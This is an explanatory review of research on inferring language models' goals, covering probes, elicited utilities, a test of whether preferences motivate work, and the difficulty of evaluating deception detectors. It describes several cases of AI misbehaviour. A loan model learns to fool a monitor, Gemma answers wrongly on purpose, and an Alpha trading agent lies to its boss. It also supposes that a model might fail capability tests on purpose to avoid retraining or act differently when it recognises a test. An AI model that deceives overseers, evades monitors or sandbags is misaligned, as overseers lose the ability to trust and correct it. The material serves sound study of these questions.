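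Other probes were used to predict the model's next ten moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time just before the model answered, compared with 42% before the model started reasoning and 25% for random guessing. The probes predicted five moves in a row correctly at most 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. As the model reasons, its activity seems to encode less about the grid's layout and more about the next move.

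A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used its map, the researchers copied internal activity into the current run from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different square. Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once could change it, but this replaces most of what the model has computed from the grid. The experiment therefore does not show that the map itself guides the model's moves.

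### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had given the models, whereas the experiments above gave them one. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options.

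They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, choosing the values that best reproduced the answers. If the average for outcome x is higher than the average for outcome y by d, and their variances add up to s², the model should choose x with probability

$$P(\text{choose } x) = \Phi(d / s)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

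Estimated utilities can fit a model's answers well only if the answers are consistent. They cannot fit well if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed such a cycle. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

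Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny having such preferences if someone asks directly. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in their values of b. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of about 10 if a is 1, but only about 3 if a is 2. A model can therefore have an extreme exchange rate because its preferences depend little on the number of lives or because it strongly favours one country.

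GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages, with spelling mistakes, with different wording, and after long passages about unrelated programming problems. But the order of the options mattered when a choice was close. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcomes the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had a habit of choosing one letter.

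A model's consistent answers are evidence of a drive only if they predict what the model does when its actions have consequences. Nobody receives a kayak when the model answers "A", so the model's drive towards receiving a kayak is zero in the comparative sense. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would also be zero, because the model cannot influence the outcome.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate models

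Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this prediction. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models. The estimated utilities predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to estimate them, so the preferences were again consistent. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

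Three other language models judged the entries without being told which prompt had produced them. Zhou and Ackerman made three other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would detect the difference.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
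| Urges the model to do well | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model a world-class writer or translator | Calls it a skilled one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either. The models could have done better, since urging them improved their work.

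The models may value the outcome but not have believed that a sponsor would fund it. Harmful outcomes made their work worse, which is some evidence against this explanation because it shows that a promised outcome can affect a model's work. However, training to avoid harmful requests could have the same effect even if the models had no belief about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and a preference might affect something other than writing quality. Their result still counts against treating consistent choices as goals that guide a model's behaviour in general.

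Preferences may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, but found mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Recommending a donation resembles choosing between "A" and "B" much more than writing a good essay does.

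How researchers measure preferences also matters. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers to preference questions with its choices in the final round of games, when it has no later rounds to plan for. Preferences estimated from the answers predicted the games' outcomes imperfectly, and the most consistent mismatch was in the money the model earned for itself.

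Prompts can also shift choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between ordinary and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure instead of for practical reasons. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, while paying with a gift card had a much smaller one. People show similar effects, so this does not prove that models lack preferences. But an observer who used only one version of the prompt could mistake an effect of its wording for a stable goal.

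### Uncertain beliefs and role-play

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to infer a language model's goals. They want to test tools that detect when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. This requires examples of deception that researchers can label with confidence, and to label them, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

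We can usually assume that an animal's goal involves food, danger, fighting or mating, which makes its beliefs easier to infer from its actions. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, as with the mouse that walks away from cheese. An experimenter can test the mouse by putting cheese right in front of it, but an equivalent test for a language model is harder to find because the model's beliefs depend heavily on the prompt.

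Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret agent guarding classified documents. The prompt describes a security breach, and the president then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini assured the president that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. This answer counts as dishonest in the test. But Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, and an author who writes a lie for a character is not trying to deceive the reader.

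In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, which suggests that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. If so, calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie. The effect was different when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. In the secret-agent test and similar ones, Gemini almost always abandoned its character when told to stop role-playing.

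A wrong answer can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer would help build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3, one of Google's smaller models, often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would have had good reason to leave out the explanation.

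The comparative definition avoids some of these difficulties. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications and rewarded for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor or acquired a reflex. In either case, an observer can change only the nationality on an application and measure how much this affects the chance of a loan. If applicants of certain nationalities are more likely to get a loan, the model has a drive towards favouring them, compared with a model that ignores nationality. But to predict what it would do without the monitor, the observer needs to know whether it planned to fool the monitor.

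Smith and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more, though they think none is enough alone. Researchers can vary a prompt and see which details change the model's behaviour. They can study models that use tools, whose actions might contradict their statements. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Current models struggle with complicated deception unless they write out a plan, but future models may manage without one or learn to hide it.

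### Good behaviour as a means to something else

A model could also behave well because doing so serves some other goal, such as avoiding retraining. It might fail a test of dangerous abilities on purpose. Everitt and colleagues' method would not detect this if the model also underperformed on the subtasks on purpose.

A model would have to recognise a test to behave differently in it, and there is some evidence that models can. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was likely to have written the prompts in the collection that includes the secret-agent test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, but it rarely gave these answers for prompts from real users. The question may have drawn attention to the prompts' artificial parts, so the result does not show that Gemini would notice them without being asked. Even so, good behaviour in an obviously artificial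 test is weaker evidence about how a model behaves elsewhere.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on whether AI models "scheme", or pursue hidden goals, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites it in describing the evidence for scheming as limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

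Controls matter for interpreting one well-known test, in which a model plays a trading program called Alpha, receives an inside tip, and can then lie to its boss about having used it. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a lie is clearly deception, because the model may only be playing the part. To test whether a dog that whines at the door is trying to mislead its owner, they suggest checking whether it behaves differently when the owner is obviously sceptical. A similar control for the trading test would be to tell the model that its boss has already seen the tip. If the model denied having the tip just as often, it would probably not be lying to change what its boss believed.
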